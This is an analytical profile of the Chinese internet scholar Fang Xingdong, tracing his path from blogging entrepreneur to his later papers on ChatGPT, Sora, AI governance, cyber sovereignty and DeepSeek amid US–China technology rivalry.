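# Fang Xingdong on ChatGPT, AI governance and US–China technology competition

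## Fang Xingdong's career and ideas before ChatGPT, 1999 to 2022

Fang Xingdong (方兴东) is a Chinese internet researcher and former entrepreneur. He became known in 1999 for a book attacking Microsoft's dominance of the software market, founded one of China's first blog sites in 2002, and later moved into university research on digital media and internet governance. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Fang has written many papers on how artificial intelligence changes public communication, which companies and countries control it, and how the rivalry between the United States and China affects everyone else's access to it. He wrote most of them with colleagues, often with the media scholar Zhong Xiangming (钟祥铭).

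Fang is executive director of Zhejiang University's international communication research centre and head of the Wuzhen Digital Civilization Institute (乌镇数字文明研究院), according to *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究*, a report on AI and global inequality that Fang, Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026. The report belongs to a series from the think-tank programme of the World Internet Conference, China's main forum on internet policy, which is held every year in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province. Fang now works close to Chinese internet diplomacy, though his early career was far removed from it.

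### The quarrel with Microsoft

The title of the 1999 book translates roughly as "Stand up and challenge Microsoft's hegemony". Complaints about Microsoft were common that year, and the US government was itself suing the company over its monopoly in PC operating systems. But Chinese diplomats and newspapers use the word hegemony (霸权) for a great power that bullies weaker ones, so Fang's title presented Microsoft's market share as a matter of national dependence.

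Fang spent those years "scratching out a living writing articles criticising Microsoft", according to the South China Morning Post's *Blog founder seeks success writ large*. He also founded Internet Lab (互联网实验室), a consultancy that studies the internet industry. Huanqiu's *方兴东* (2020), an author biography on the website of the newspaper Global Times, still lists him as the consultancy's director.

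In July 2002 Fang found that several websites had taken down his articles against Microsoft, including Sina, one of the largest portals where Chinese users read news. He blamed commercial pressure, according to China Daily's *Chinese blogs ready to rumble amid expectations* (2005). His account did not involve state censors. The episode left him disillusioned with the internet until a friend showed him blogging, which let writers publish without going through a portal's editors.

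### Blogchina

*The Rise of the Chinese Blogosphere* (Tai, 2010) dates Fang's founding of Blogchina to August 2002. China Daily's *China's leading blogger has NASDAQ ambitions* (2005) reports that he was blogging in the late 1990s and started the commercial site only in 2004. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that his 1990s writing was online commentary that people later called blogging, and that outside money arrived in 2004.

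Fang also supplied the Chinese word for "blog", *boke* (博客), which imitates the English sound and can also mean a knowledgeable person. He wrote a long "Declaration of Chinese Bloggers" to promote the medium. Others were promoting it too. DW's *Hope in dialogue* (2009) describes Isaac Mao, who founded the first Chinese bloggers' conference, as another internet pioneer, and mentions an early appeal on cnblog.org for thousands of Chinese to take up blogging.

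Fang was drawn to blogs partly for technical reasons. He told a reporter in 2005 that a personal website stood alone, whereas blogs connected people through links, quotations, comments and RSS, a format that lets readers follow new posts from many sites. Chen Tong, a vice president of Sina, said in late 2004 that he still could not tell a blog from a bulletin board. A year later he doubted that blogs would become a significant news medium, because people would keep turning to the Xinhua News Agency and similar providers.

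Some early evidence supported Fang on breaking news. An earthquake shook the city of Jiujiang at 8:49 a.m. on November 26, 2005. A blogger in Wuhan posted a report on Fang's site at 9:04, at least 15 minutes before the traditional media, according to Beijing Review (2008). The year before, a 50-year-old blogger had broken the story of a killing on a Beijing shopping street, and newspapers followed his reports. But both bloggers just happened to be nearby, and Fang conceded that most Chinese bloggers wrote about their feelings and daily lives.

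The site's business depended on hopes of very rapid growth. It had raised US$500,000 in seed money, and its 2004 revenue was 2 million yuan (about US$247,000), compared with US$200 million at Sina. About 60 percent of the site's revenue came from advertising by companies such as Nokia and Samsung. In July 2005 Fang renamed the site Bokee, forecast that revenue would rise fifteenfold within the year, and said he would list the company on Nasdaq by the end of 2006. He expected the site to have 20 million bloggers by December. At the time it had about 2 million accounts, and only about 400,000 of their owners posted at least once a month.

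Venture capital firms put in another US$10 million that September. The South China Morning Post reported that this would bring the investors' total holding to 30 percent and that Fang was aiming for a market value above US$1 billion. It also noted that no Chinese blog host had yet broken even. By late November Fang was estimating that all of China would have 10 million blogs by the end of the year, half the number he had forecast in July for his own site.

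The company fell apart within months of the funding and never went public. Several of the causes were probably already visible. Blogging earned little money anywhere. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bokee had positioned itself for elite bloggers, while its two main rivals, Blogcn and Blogbus, went after the mass market. Sina, the portal that had removed Fang's articles three years earlier, launched its own blog competition in the same month that Bokee received its funding, and recruited film stars, musicians and writers to attract readers. Bokee had a few hundred thousand active writers and no obvious way to compete with a portal that had 101 million registered users.

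The site outlived the venture. According to Tai, the company still reported an average of 1.2 million logins a day in late 2008. Wang Junxiu (王俊秀), who had helped found the site, became its chief executive.

### From business to the university

Fang took a doctorate in journalism and communication at Tsinghua University in Beijing and built a second career in research. He started the Oral History of the Internet, a project to record the recollections of people who built and ran the network, and became chief expert of a state-funded study that applies the same method to the internet's first fifty years. According to its full title, the study covers the "laws and trends" of those years as well as their history. Fang has the same aim in his later work, where he tends to place a new technology in a sequence of stages and reason from that sequence.

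Fang was dean of the journalism school at Shantou University in southern China. By November 2020 he headed an institute on the internet and society at the Communication University of Zhejiang (浙江传媒学院), a separate institution from Zhejiang University, where he later became a professor. Huanqiu credits him with about thirty books on the internet and more than seventy papers in leading Chinese journals, and calls one paper the most cited in Chinese communication research over the preceding decade. That paper examines how information spreads through WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, and how to govern it.

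### Super platforms

Chinese writers use the term "super platform" (超级平台) for a digital company, such as the one behind WeChat, that is so large that it acts as infrastructure and sets rules for its users and for other firms. Fang was one of the early promoters in China of this idea and of applying antitrust law to internet companies. A shop or newspaper that leaves a super platform loses its customers or readers, because their messages and payments are already there. Size alone does not give a company this power, since a large retailer's customers can shop elsewhere.

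*数字社会背景下超级平台私权力的法律规制*, a later legal study of the private power of super platforms, traces that power to three sources. Users sign rights away when they accept the terms of service. Governments delegate authority to the company or silently let the company take it. The company also gives itself power by getting to a technology before any rules exist for it. The study proposes remedies for each source in turn: standard templates for user agreements and a way of grading companies' compliance with them, legal limits on delegated authority, and a stronger right for users to have an algorithm's decisions explained. It aims to restrain the platforms while keeping them, since it also holds that they drive economic growth.

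A second strand of the literature treats super platforms as a problem between states. Yang (2025), in *超级平台国家安全自治及其监管*, argues that the largest platforms have moved into national security, which governments once monopolized, and that they take part in world politics and are often where it takes place. According to Yang, the United States steers its platforms informally, which lets it exert influence in other countries without the limits that domestic and international law would place on a government. Yang wants China to support the global growth of its own large platforms and to press for international oversight through the United Nations.

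Neither of these is Fang's own theory, but together they cover his concerns from 1999, when his target was a company that was both a monopolist and foreign. He still objects to monopoly in the 2026 report, where he and his colleagues describe how a few American technology companies lock customers in through proprietary standards and high switching costs. None of the report's five groups of recommendations calls for breaking the companies up, which is surprising from an old advocate of antitrust. Fang and his co-authors instead recommend freely available AI models and international rules, which would make the dominant companies easier to do without.

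### Digital civilization

The other idea, digital civilization (数字文明), appears in the name of Fang's institute in Wuzhen. The idea is that digital technology is bringing a new stage of civilization, after the agricultural and industrial ones. The phrase has official standing. Xi Jinping, China's leader, used it in a September 2021 letter to the World Internet Conference, expressing the wish that digital civilization should benefit the people of all countries. In that setting the phrase also has a diplomatic meaning, that the new stage belongs to everyone and China intends to help shape it.

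Fang and colleagues never define the term in the 2026 report, but they describe AI as a theory of stages would predict. They call it "cognitive infrastructure" and a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through the whole economy and makes many other innovations possible. They go further and describe an "ontological shift" in production. In their account, people have until now done the work with machines assisting them, but in the system now forming, people and AI produce together, and AI helps create knowledge, allocate resources and even design institutions. The phrase "relations of production" comes from Marxist theory, in which a change in the means of production eventually remakes society.

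The scheme leaves AI's place unclear. The report describes a digital age, whose basic infrastructure was broadband and devices, and an intelligent age, which runs on high-performance computing, data centres and advanced chips. AI could be the mature stage of digital civilization or the start of whatever comes after it. The difference is small for most purposes. On either reading, a country without AI is missing a stage of history and not merely a product, which partly explains why Fang writes so urgently about unequal access. The claim would also be hard to test, since almost any pace of change can count as the early part of a new civilization.

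The report's ending also uses official vocabulary, expressing the hope that AI will serve a "community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese foreign policy. The internet version of the phrase, a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", appears in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019), a paper that Chinese research institutions issued at that year's World Internet Conference and that China Daily published in English.

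### From blogs to cyber sovereignty

That 2019 paper is the clearest guide to what cyber sovereignty means in Chinese usage. The concept extends national sovereignty to the internet, giving each state supreme and independent authority over the networks, companies, online conduct and information in its territory. The rival view holds that, because the internet crosses borders, governments should share authority over it with engineers, companies, civic groups and others. The Chinese position gives states the leading role and puts the United Nations at the centre.

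Fang has become known as a supporter of cyber sovereignty and an occasional writer for the Global Times, which has the same publisher as the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Quartz headlined an article about the Global Times "Inside the Global Times, China’s hawkish, belligerent state tabloid." Fang's views seem to have changed sharply since 2005, when he wanted every Chinese person to write a blog and speak their mind online.

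Fang's support for cyber sovereignty is less of a reversal than it looks, because the early Fang was never mainly a critic of the state. Foreign observers tended to assume that Chinese bloggers were. Hu (2005), in *博客在中國*, an essay on blogs in China, quotes the American columnist Nicholas Kristof's suggestion that the Communist Party might have met its real adversary in the internet. Hu answers that Western observers overlook how little succeeds in China without strong government backing, and points to the country's 103 million internet users. In those years Fang's opponents were Microsoft and the portals. Someone whose chief fear was a foreign company's control of his country's computers could come to support cyber sovereignty without changing many of his views. The last page of the 2026 report calls technological monopoly the greatest inequality, a view he could already have held in 1999.

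Fang changed his mind about whom to trust to counter concentrated power. In 2002 his answer was to give everybody a publishing tool. Cyber sovereignty gives the job to governments, along with authority over information, including what bloggers write. Wang Junxiu's path shows that the two commitments did not have to go together. Fang's former partner opposed the government's 2009 plan to put Green Dam filtering software on every new computer, and in July 2010 the portal Sohu removed his blog along with those of other prominent commentators.

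The 2026 report uses "sovereignty" more narrowly than the 2019 paper. Fang and colleagues worry that developing countries that rent computing from foreign cloud companies place their health, financial and government data under those companies' rules and foreign jurisdiction. They recommend "sovereign clouds", data centres under a country's own control, and techniques that let several countries train a model together without sending raw data abroad. They also call for a balance between openness and sovereign security. The report does not discuss the control of speech, the part of cyber sovereignty that is hardest to reconcile with Fang's blogging years.

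## ChatGPT and Sora as a communication revolution and a crisis of control, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese internet users became fascinated with it. They searched for "ChatGPT" more than people in any other country, according to *Buzz Across Borders*, a study of the media hype. Irene Zhang (2023) reported in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that by late February 2023 every major Chinese technology company was working on its own chatbot, and a co-founder of the takeaway company Meituan had come out of retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI.

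Academics were just as keen. *涌现的问题域*, a review of Chinese new-media research in 2023, describes ChatGPT's uses and social effects as central to that year's debate. Much of the writing advised newsrooms. *永恒悖论*, a systematic review of Chinese papers on ChatGPT and journalism, criticizes scholars for urging the news industry to solve its problems by adopting the technology, as they had done earlier with big data, virtual reality and the metaverse. Fang and his co-authors were more interested in whether the new systems could be controlled, and by whom.

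### The Collingridge dilemma

In March 2023 Zhong Xiangming, Fang and Gu Yeye (顾烨烨) published an article in the journal 传媒观察 that treats ChatGPT as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge set out the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but has no good way of knowing what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

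Collingridge used the motor car as an example. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission examining the car's problems worried most about the dust it raised from untarred roads. Few people owned a car, so the authorities had plenty of power over its future, but they did not know how to use it. Sixty years later people knew about smog and road deaths, but by then millions lived where they could not shop or get to work without driving.

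In early 2023 people could see that ChatGPT made it possible to forge notices and ghost-write essays, but nobody could tell whether these were the harms that would matter. On February 16 a forged notice written by ChatGPT went viral in Hangzhou. It announced, in convincing official language, that the government would lift its limits on private car use. The next day the University of Hong Kong temporarily banned the chatbot from academic work.

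Some early warnings also rested on weak evidence. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a newsletter roundup from that February, quotes two scholars at the Communication University of China who feared ChatGPT would become a weapon of "cognitive warfare". They cited an exchange in which ChatGPT supposedly said that the United States could shoot down a stray Chinese civilian balloon, but that China could not do the same to an American one. The newsletter's writer tried to reproduce the exchange and failed.

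China regulated generative AI early. On August 31, 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced the first batch of large models registered under its interim rules for generative AI services. By July 1, 2025, 433 models had been registered, according to Zhang Hongzhong, a media scholar who reviewed a book on AI and news organizations that year. Registration lets officials know which company to contact when something goes wrong, but it doesn't help them predict what will go wrong.

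The subtitle of the March 2023 article offers a "path to a breakthrough" (突破路径). Collingridge advised relying less on foresight and preferring technologies and policies that are easy to reverse. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers is fairly easy to control in this way, since the company can change or withdraw it within a day. It is much harder to withdraw a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, because copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides. This complicates Fang's case for freely available models, which by 2026 he was recommending as an answer to monopoly. Such models weaken the dominant companies' grip, but they also give up some of the control that Collingridge thought most worth keeping.

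Another response is to slow down. *从ChatGPT审视负责任创新*, a paper on ChatGPT and "responsible innovation", argues that the usual ethical procedures become a formality once people, companies and countries compete. It proposes "responsible stagnation", which means holding innovation back until institutions catch up, and calls for responsible great powers to write an international framework for AI. The diagnosis seems right, but the remedy requires the competing powers to agree to stop competing, and the paper's own account of competition is a reason to doubt that they would.

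In *Sora与新控制危机*, a paper on OpenAI's Sora video generator, Fang, Zhong and Song (2024) call a new and efficient system of global cooperation the top priority. Fang returned to global governance in a 2025 paper.

### Intelligent media

Fang made his second argument of 2023 in a paper on ChatGPT's "communication revolution" (传播革命). He claimed that intelligent media (智能媒体), meaning services such as ChatGPT, were ending the dominance of social media. In intelligent communication (智能传播), which takes place through these services, AI systems produce, select and deliver the content.

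Suppose someone wants to know whether a new tax will affect them. In the age of mass media, they read a newspaper article written by a reporter and chosen by an editor. On social media, they find posts by friends, accountants and strangers. The platform's ranking system determines which posts appear first, and the platform's owner can change the ranking or delete posts. A chatbot writes the answer itself, and there may be no author to look up or competing post to compare it with. Most of the selection happened out of sight, when the developer chose the training data and trained the model to favor certain kinds of answer.

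So power moves from the owner of the platform where people talk to the maker of the AI that talks to them. This power can reach across languages. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that the company had trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, to follow instructions almost entirely in English. The model had learned to follow them in other languages too, and Leike did not know why. People rating answers in English had apparently shaped how the model would respond to someone writing in Chinese.

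Other Chinese media scholars described a similar change more cautiously. Writing in 2024, Zhang Zhi'an, Li Xinying and He Hanfu identify two recent shifts in journalism. First, platforms let many new people gather and distribute news alongside professionals. Then generative AI began an era of human-machine collaboration, in which professionals, users and AI all produce content. Fang makes the stronger claim that intelligent media take over the leading position.

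The Hangzhou notice fits the cautious version better. ChatGPT wrote the text for one user, but it fooled people because residents shared a screenshot of it on social media. Fake video also needs social media to reach a wide audience. The Berkman Klein Center's *chatbots and deepfakes are eroding our shared reality* (2025) summarizes an essay in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman predicts that invented footage will soon influence a major election. Such footage could hardly do that if it stayed inside the app where somebody made it.

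Fang was also early, at least for China. In a 2025 article on how large models are changing communication, Zhang Hongzhong writes that people in the media industry and universities noticed the models' potential at the beginning of 2023, while the public's understanding stayed limited. He says this changed when DeepSeek's chatbot and similar products arrived in early 2025. Fang later used the term "mainstreaming gap" (主流化鸿沟) for this kind of delay between a technology's early enthusiasts and the wider public.

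By 2026 the general direction of the forecast looked right. Sun Wei, a communication scholar at Fudan University, begins a 2026 article on intelligent media by observing that generative AI is gradually becoming a general-purpose medium. City University of Hong Kong's *From Computational Social Science to Social Impact* quotes Vincent Wang Xiaohui, a professor who believes that social media may have passed the peak of their influence and that people now talk more about chatbots. But people can talk more about chatbots and still spend hours on WeChat, and neither scholar gives figures on where people spend their time or get their news. There is good support for the claim that AI has become a major medium, but not for the claim that it has displaced social media as the dominant one. AI and social media may be hard to separate anyway, since AI-written material fills social feeds and AI systems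 rank it.

### Revolution or bubble

In *ChatGPT革命的理性研判与中国对策* (2023; roughly, "A rational assessment of the ChatGPT revolution and China's response"), Fang and Zhong asked whether ChatGPT was a revolution or a bubble. They assessed this using a model they called GGI-CHI, and considered whether ChatGPT met the test for a general-purpose technology.

Economists often abbreviate "general-purpose technology" to GPT, but in ChatGPT the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". A general-purpose technology must be widely adopted, lead to many further inventions, and keep improving. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb and the dynamo to show how such a technology differs from others. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but that growth stopped once every workshop had electric light. The dynamo, which generates electric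 current, led to new machines and new ways of organizing factories, and productivity kept rising.

In early 2023 ChatGPT clearly met only the first part of the test. Yi Weidong, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said at the time that hundreds of millions of people had already tried it. The other two parts take years to observe. In 2025 Baily and colleagues found suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", which, like the microscope, makes research itself more productive. They still considered its future effect on productivity uncertain. Fang and Zhong chose the right test for the narrower question of what kind of technology this is, and the later evidence favours calling it a revolution.

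The economist Wen Yi argued in July 2023 that ChatGPT was a milestone within the third industrial revolution, not the start of a fourth, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Wen Yi* (2023). The distinction matters to Fang, who has a theory of historical stages, but it would be difficult to name a policy that depends on it. Zhang Hui, Liu Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT：从技术创新到范式革命*, more usefully compared ChatGPT with other products. They judged it a partly incremental improvement over OpenAI's earlier products but a breakthrough relative to competitors' products.

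That finding fits the first of Fang and Zhong's two comparisons, in which they called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI. Smartphones and much of the iPhone's technology already existed, but Apple put that technology into a form that ordinary people could use and other companies could build on. ChatGPT likewise gave the public a simple way to use language models that researchers had been developing for years. Yi Weidong made nearly the same comparison, describing ChatGPT as a platform on which people would build AI applications, much as they build smartphone apps.

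The second comparison was to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The launch showed Americans that a rival had overtaken them, and their government responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science education. Fang and Zhong thought ChatGPT might be a similar "satellite moment" for China. Their caution is reasonable, because a foreign success becomes such a moment only if the country that has fallen behind reorganizes itself in response.

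On February 13, 2023, the city of Beijing published a white paper that promised to support leading companies building models "comparable to ChatGPT". The city had also opened 15,880 public-sector datasets for use as training material. Zhang Hui and colleagues described ChatGPT as an important link in a set of "chokepoint" (卡脖子) technologies, meaning those that foreigners can cut off. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, was calmer at a press conference on February 24, where he said ChatGPT was "quite popular these days" and talked about ethics.

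Fang and Zhong also warned that ChatGPT had not proved it could keep its lead. Fang had good reason for this concern because he had watched Bokee lose to Sina. The warning proved correct in China almost by default, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and hundreds of domestic models took its place. OpenAI's fame did not protect its other products either. Sora, the video generator that alarmed Fang and his colleagues in 2024, has since become the subject of *The lessons from Sora's death*, a City University of Hong Kong notice about a newspaper column whose Chinese title is a question about who beat the AI that burned the most money.

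In the spring of 2023, they advised Chinese companies to go global. Several of the experts whom Pekingnology quotes hoped instead for a good Chinese substitute for ChatGPT in the home market, and they thought the search company Baidu would build it. Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that Baidu's understanding of Chinese culture would help it match foreign products. But a reporter for the business news site Jiemian had pointed out a weakness in a home-market strategy that February. English accounted for 60.4 percent of the content on the world's top 10 million websites in 2021, and Chinese for 1.4 percent. The reporter also complained that Chinese platforms walled off their data and cared more about traffic than quality. A company that trained its model on the Chinese web and sold it only in China would have had less training text and fewer paying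 customers.

Another objection applies to both going global and the satellite comparison. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor argues that the ability to spread a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more than the ability to invent it. It finds that China has an "AI implementation gap", and points to the limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. If that is correct, China could match the best American model in a Sputnik-style race and still leave most of its factories and hospitals unchanged, and foreign sales would not close the gap either.

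The advice is also hard to reconcile with the March 2023 article, in which Fang, Zhong and Gu warned that society learns what a technology does too late to change it easily. If Chinese companies competed with American ones to sell AI worldwide, people would come to depend on it sooner, and governments would have less time to change it. One can defend both positions despite this trade-off, perhaps by arguing that a country without strong companies has no say over the rules.

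### The control crisis

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes video from a written description, in February 2024. Fang, Zhong and Song Keyang (宋珂扬) published their paper about it that May, months before the public could use Sora. They argue that ChatGPT and Sora together began to bring AI-generated content fully into the mainstream, and that human society faces a new "control crisis" (控制危机), to be followed by a "control revolution" (控制革命).

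The pair of terms very probably comes from *The Control Revolution* (1986) by the American sociologist James Beniger, although Fang and colleagues do not name him in their abstract. Beniger wrote about the nineteenth century, when steam power moved goods and people faster than anyone could coordinate them, leading to railway accidents. After two trains collided head-on on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts in 1841, the company introduced strict timetables and a chain of managers who reported to one another. Factories later produced more than their customers were used to buying, and manufacturers learned to manage demand through brands and advertising. Beniger called the loss of coordination a control crisis. The control revolution was the response to it, through bureaucracy, the telegraph, mass advertising and eventually the computer.

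Fang and colleagues reverse this scheme. In Beniger's history, machines that handle energy and materials cause the crisis, and better communication and information processing solve it. In their paper, communication technology is the cause. They locate the core of the risk in how people cooperate and manage themselves now that digital technology connects them so closely. It is less clear what would help solve this crisis, as the telegraph did in Beniger's history. Their answer is the global system of cooperation, which is an institution rather than a machine, though Beniger's railway managers offer some precedent for that.

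The paper also contributes a scale of risk that does not come from Beniger. Fang and colleagues sort the risks of Sora and similar systems by cause and mechanism into four grades of 失调 (being out of adjustment). From lowest to highest, these are behavioural, functional, structural and disruptive. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Grade | Plain meaning | Possible example |
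|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (行为性) | People act wrongly on what they see | Hangzhou residents believe a forged notice about car use |
| Functional (功能性) | An institution can no longer do its job | A university cannot tell whether its students wrote their essays |
| Structural (结构性) | Relations between whole groups shift | Automation widens the gap between rich and poor |
| Disruptive (颠覆性) | The social order itself gives way | Governments and citizens lose the ability to coordinate at all |

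The English version of the abstract calls the highest grade "extinction-level dysfunction", but the Chinese word, 颠覆性, means overturning or subversive and does not imply extinction. It is the ordinary Chinese term for "disruptive" in phrases such as "disruptive technology", and Zhang Hui and colleagues use it in that sense when they call ChatGPT a disruptive innovation. The translation is unreliable in other places too. It expands AIGC (AI-generated content) as "Artificially Intelligent General Communication", and it turns a statement that problems have appeared in human cooperation into "a fundamental breakdown". Anyone who reads only the English could reasonably place Fang among those who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, but this paper is poor evidence for that.

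In *论 Sora 的伦理风险与我国治理因应*, a legal study of Sora, Liu Zubing (2024) warns of mass unemployment that could provoke a new Luddite movement, hidden discrimination that the model learns from biased video, and fraud using fake footage. Liu also lists what Chinese regulation lacks, including detailed rules for particular uses of algorithms and rules on how people may use the systems.

Liu's list would be more useful to a regulator answering a complaint, but the four grades are better at showing how one kind of harm can grow into another. A faked video of a candidate is a behavioural problem when it fools one voter, and a functional one when voters stop trusting any footage and the election no longer settles who won. The scale measures how deep a harm goes but not how likely it is. A government that started with the deepest harms would spend its effort first on the least understood danger, while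 one that started with the shallowest would repeat the mistake of Collingridge's commissioners, who focused on the dust raised by cars and missed the larger harms.

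## DeepSeek and the rivalry between China and the United States, 2025

Fang was writing newspaper columns about the American campaign against Chinese technology companies before ChatGPT existed. Much of what he and his co-authors argued about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 originated in those columns.

### Hegemony and decoupling

The US government first imposed sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in May 2019. A year later Fang told the Global Times (2020) that the two countries might reach a temporary "ceasefire" in their trade war, but that the crackdown on Chinese high tech would continue and was only beginning. In a September 2020 column he traced the crackdown back to about 2010 through a decade of reports by American think-tanks and government departments, rather than attributing it to President Trump alone.

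Fang thought the conflict was driven by American fear of losing "hegemony", a word he had also used against Microsoft in 1999. His column describes the military, Wall Street, Hollywood and Silicon Valley as the four supports of American power. He argued that the first three increasingly depended on Silicon Valley, so China's rise in technology threatened all of them. He saw both intelligence and money at stake. Edward Snowden had revealed how American agencies gathered data through phones and the internet, and Fang reasoned that they would find this harder in countries that used Chinese equipment. On the economic stakes, he quoted a February 2020 speech in which William Barr, the US attorney general, said that China had 40 percent of the world market for 5G infrastructure, and cited an estimate that 5G could open up $23 trillion of economic opportunities by 2025.

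Fang's point about intelligence is hard to reconcile with his claim that the American security case against Huawei was a pretext without evidence. If a country's choice of network supplier matters so much to spies, Washington had a reason to worry about Huawei even if it had never caught the company doing anything wrong.

Fang's advice to China combined self-reliance with openness. In *Beef up technology and engage US with new mechanisms, exchanges*, Fang (2020) called some decoupling of Chinese and US technology inevitable. He wanted China to attract foreign talent, spend more on education and basic research, and create "more public goods", which he expected to improve its reputation. He also hoped the two countries would eventually find new ways to cooperate.

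Two years later, in a June 2022 column, Fang sounded grimmer. The headline included the phrase "drop illusions" (丢掉幻想), which Mao Zedong had used about the United States in 1949. Fang wrote that most Chinese technology companies had grown over thirty years by relying on American core technology, and that they could not go back to that. He admitted that the United States had the advantage, because it had a complete innovation system of its own and would suffer less. He argued that Chinese companies had to stop developing products on the cheap and make heavy research spending normal. But he warned that China would serve Washington's aims if it shut itself off. Americans and Europeans made up only a fifth of the world's internet users, he wrote, so Chinese companies had plenty of other potential customers.

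Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, had already found that Chinese analysts, like Fang, described American policy as containment and answered it with home-grown technology, safer supply chains and diplomacy about shared benefits. Fang was more specific about how the conflict might end, naming three things that could make Washington stop: Chinese command of core technologies, Chinese companies that could beat American ones in world markets, or decoupling that hurt the United States more than China.

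### The DeepSeek moment

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Anyone could download R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. On January 27 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, or $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company in history, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025). The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Two years earlier Fang and Zhong had wondered whether ChatGPT would be a "satellite moment" for China.

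In *DeepSeek时刻* ("The DeepSeek moment", 2025), Fang, Wang Ben (王奔) and Zhong use a framework they call technology–communication–society (TCS) to discuss how DeepSeek crossed the mainstreaming gap and reached the wider public. Geoffrey Moore's 1991 marketing book, *Crossing the Chasm*, described a similar gap between enthusiasts, who buy a product because it is new, and most people, who wait until they see others like themselves getting some use out of it.

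DeepSeek reached those people. *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (Li Guojie, 2025), an essay on what DeepSeek meant for the path of AI, reports that it gained more than 100 million users in seven days, a record. Technology alone does not explain the timing very well. Chinese companies had been offering registered chatbots to the public since August 2023, and most people had taken little notice. R1 was free and better than most of them, but it also made the front pages because a Hangzhou firm had frightened investors on Wall Street. This is decent evidence for treating communication as a separate part of the framework, though a single case cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of the product.

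*DeepSeek流行叙事陷阱与创新叙事* (2025), by Fang, Dong Lixue (董丽雪) and Wang, addresses how news about DeepSeek could also mislead. Its title contrasts the "traps" in popular stories about DeepSeek with a story about innovation. The 2026 report cites the article when it argues that DeepSeek's importance goes beyond its models' performance or its commercial strength, and lies in how open collaboration, better algorithms and careful engineering can challenge the belief that frontier AI belongs to whoever has the most capital.

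Many accounts of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 covered only its test scores and its cost. HKU Business School's *DeepSeek vs. OpenAI* (2025) opens by reporting that R1 matched o1 after training that cost $5.57 million, 5 percent of the cost of GPT-4. Li went further and wrote that Chinese technology companies had turned from pursuers into "rewriters of the rules".

Money still matters to innovation, however. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek did not have to please outside investors and could afford years of research. Its success seems to owe more to the kind of heavy research spending Fang recommended in 2022 than to thrift.

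### The impossible triangle

In a 2025 paper in the social science journal of Hunan Normal University, Zhong, Fang and Song Keyang describe the problem that DeepSeek is supposed to solve. They call it the "impossible triangle" (不可能三角) of technology, capital and politics, and the 2026 report restates it.

The name comes from economics, where the "Impossible Trinity" means that a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest-rate policy, but not all three. The World Internet Conference's English edition of the 2026 report uses the same phrase. In Fang's triangle, technology, capital and politics each strengthen the others' hold, so it is closer to a vicious circle than to a choice of two out of three.

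Building a frontier model takes computing power, data and highly skilled people, which tend to be concentrated in a few places. Fang and colleagues put the estimated computing cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Most countries and companies cannot pay that, so they rent what others have built.

The cost gives an advantage to those with capital. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, almost 12 times the $9.3 billion invested in China. Venture capital favours quick returns, which come from customers who cannot easily leave. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta develop frontier models and also control cloud services, data centres and the applications people use. Suppose a hospital builds its appointment system on one company's model, stores its records in that company's cloud and trains its staff to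 use that company's software. If a rival later offered a better model at half the price, the hospital would have to move its data, rewrite its programs and retrain its staff to switch. Each new customer also makes the dominant service more attractive to software developers, and small competitors end up forced out or bought.

Politics completes the cycle that Fang and colleagues describe. In their account, technology companies and national security agencies come to share an interest, and governments protect the companies' lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by forming exclusive alliances. Fang and colleagues say these measures divide a scientific community that had been open, and discourage researchers from sharing code and working with foreign colleagues. Countries then build separate supply chains, which makes research more expensive and riskier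 for everyone. A poorer country falls behind if it ignores AI, but if it builds on foreign technology, a supplier's government may cut it off. Either way, computing power stays concentrated and the cycle repeats.

The account of lock-in is the most convincing part. The investment figures need more care because they count only private money and leave out the Chinese state's spending. The political part of the argument also depends on companies and governments agreeing more than they do. Export controls cost Nvidia sales in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called them a failure in 2025.

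Science has also not split as cleanly as the authors suggest. Li reports that Microsoft quickly added R1 to its Azure cloud service. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained the model on American chips. The controls have divided the hardware market much more than the exchange of models and methods.

### Intelligent public goods

DeepSeek appeals to Fang and his co-authors because it seems to weaken the triangle at its starting point, the cost of technology. Foreign aid and donated computers do not change who owns the models, but a cheap model that anyone can download and adapt lets a university in a poorer country build on it without paying an American company for every use.

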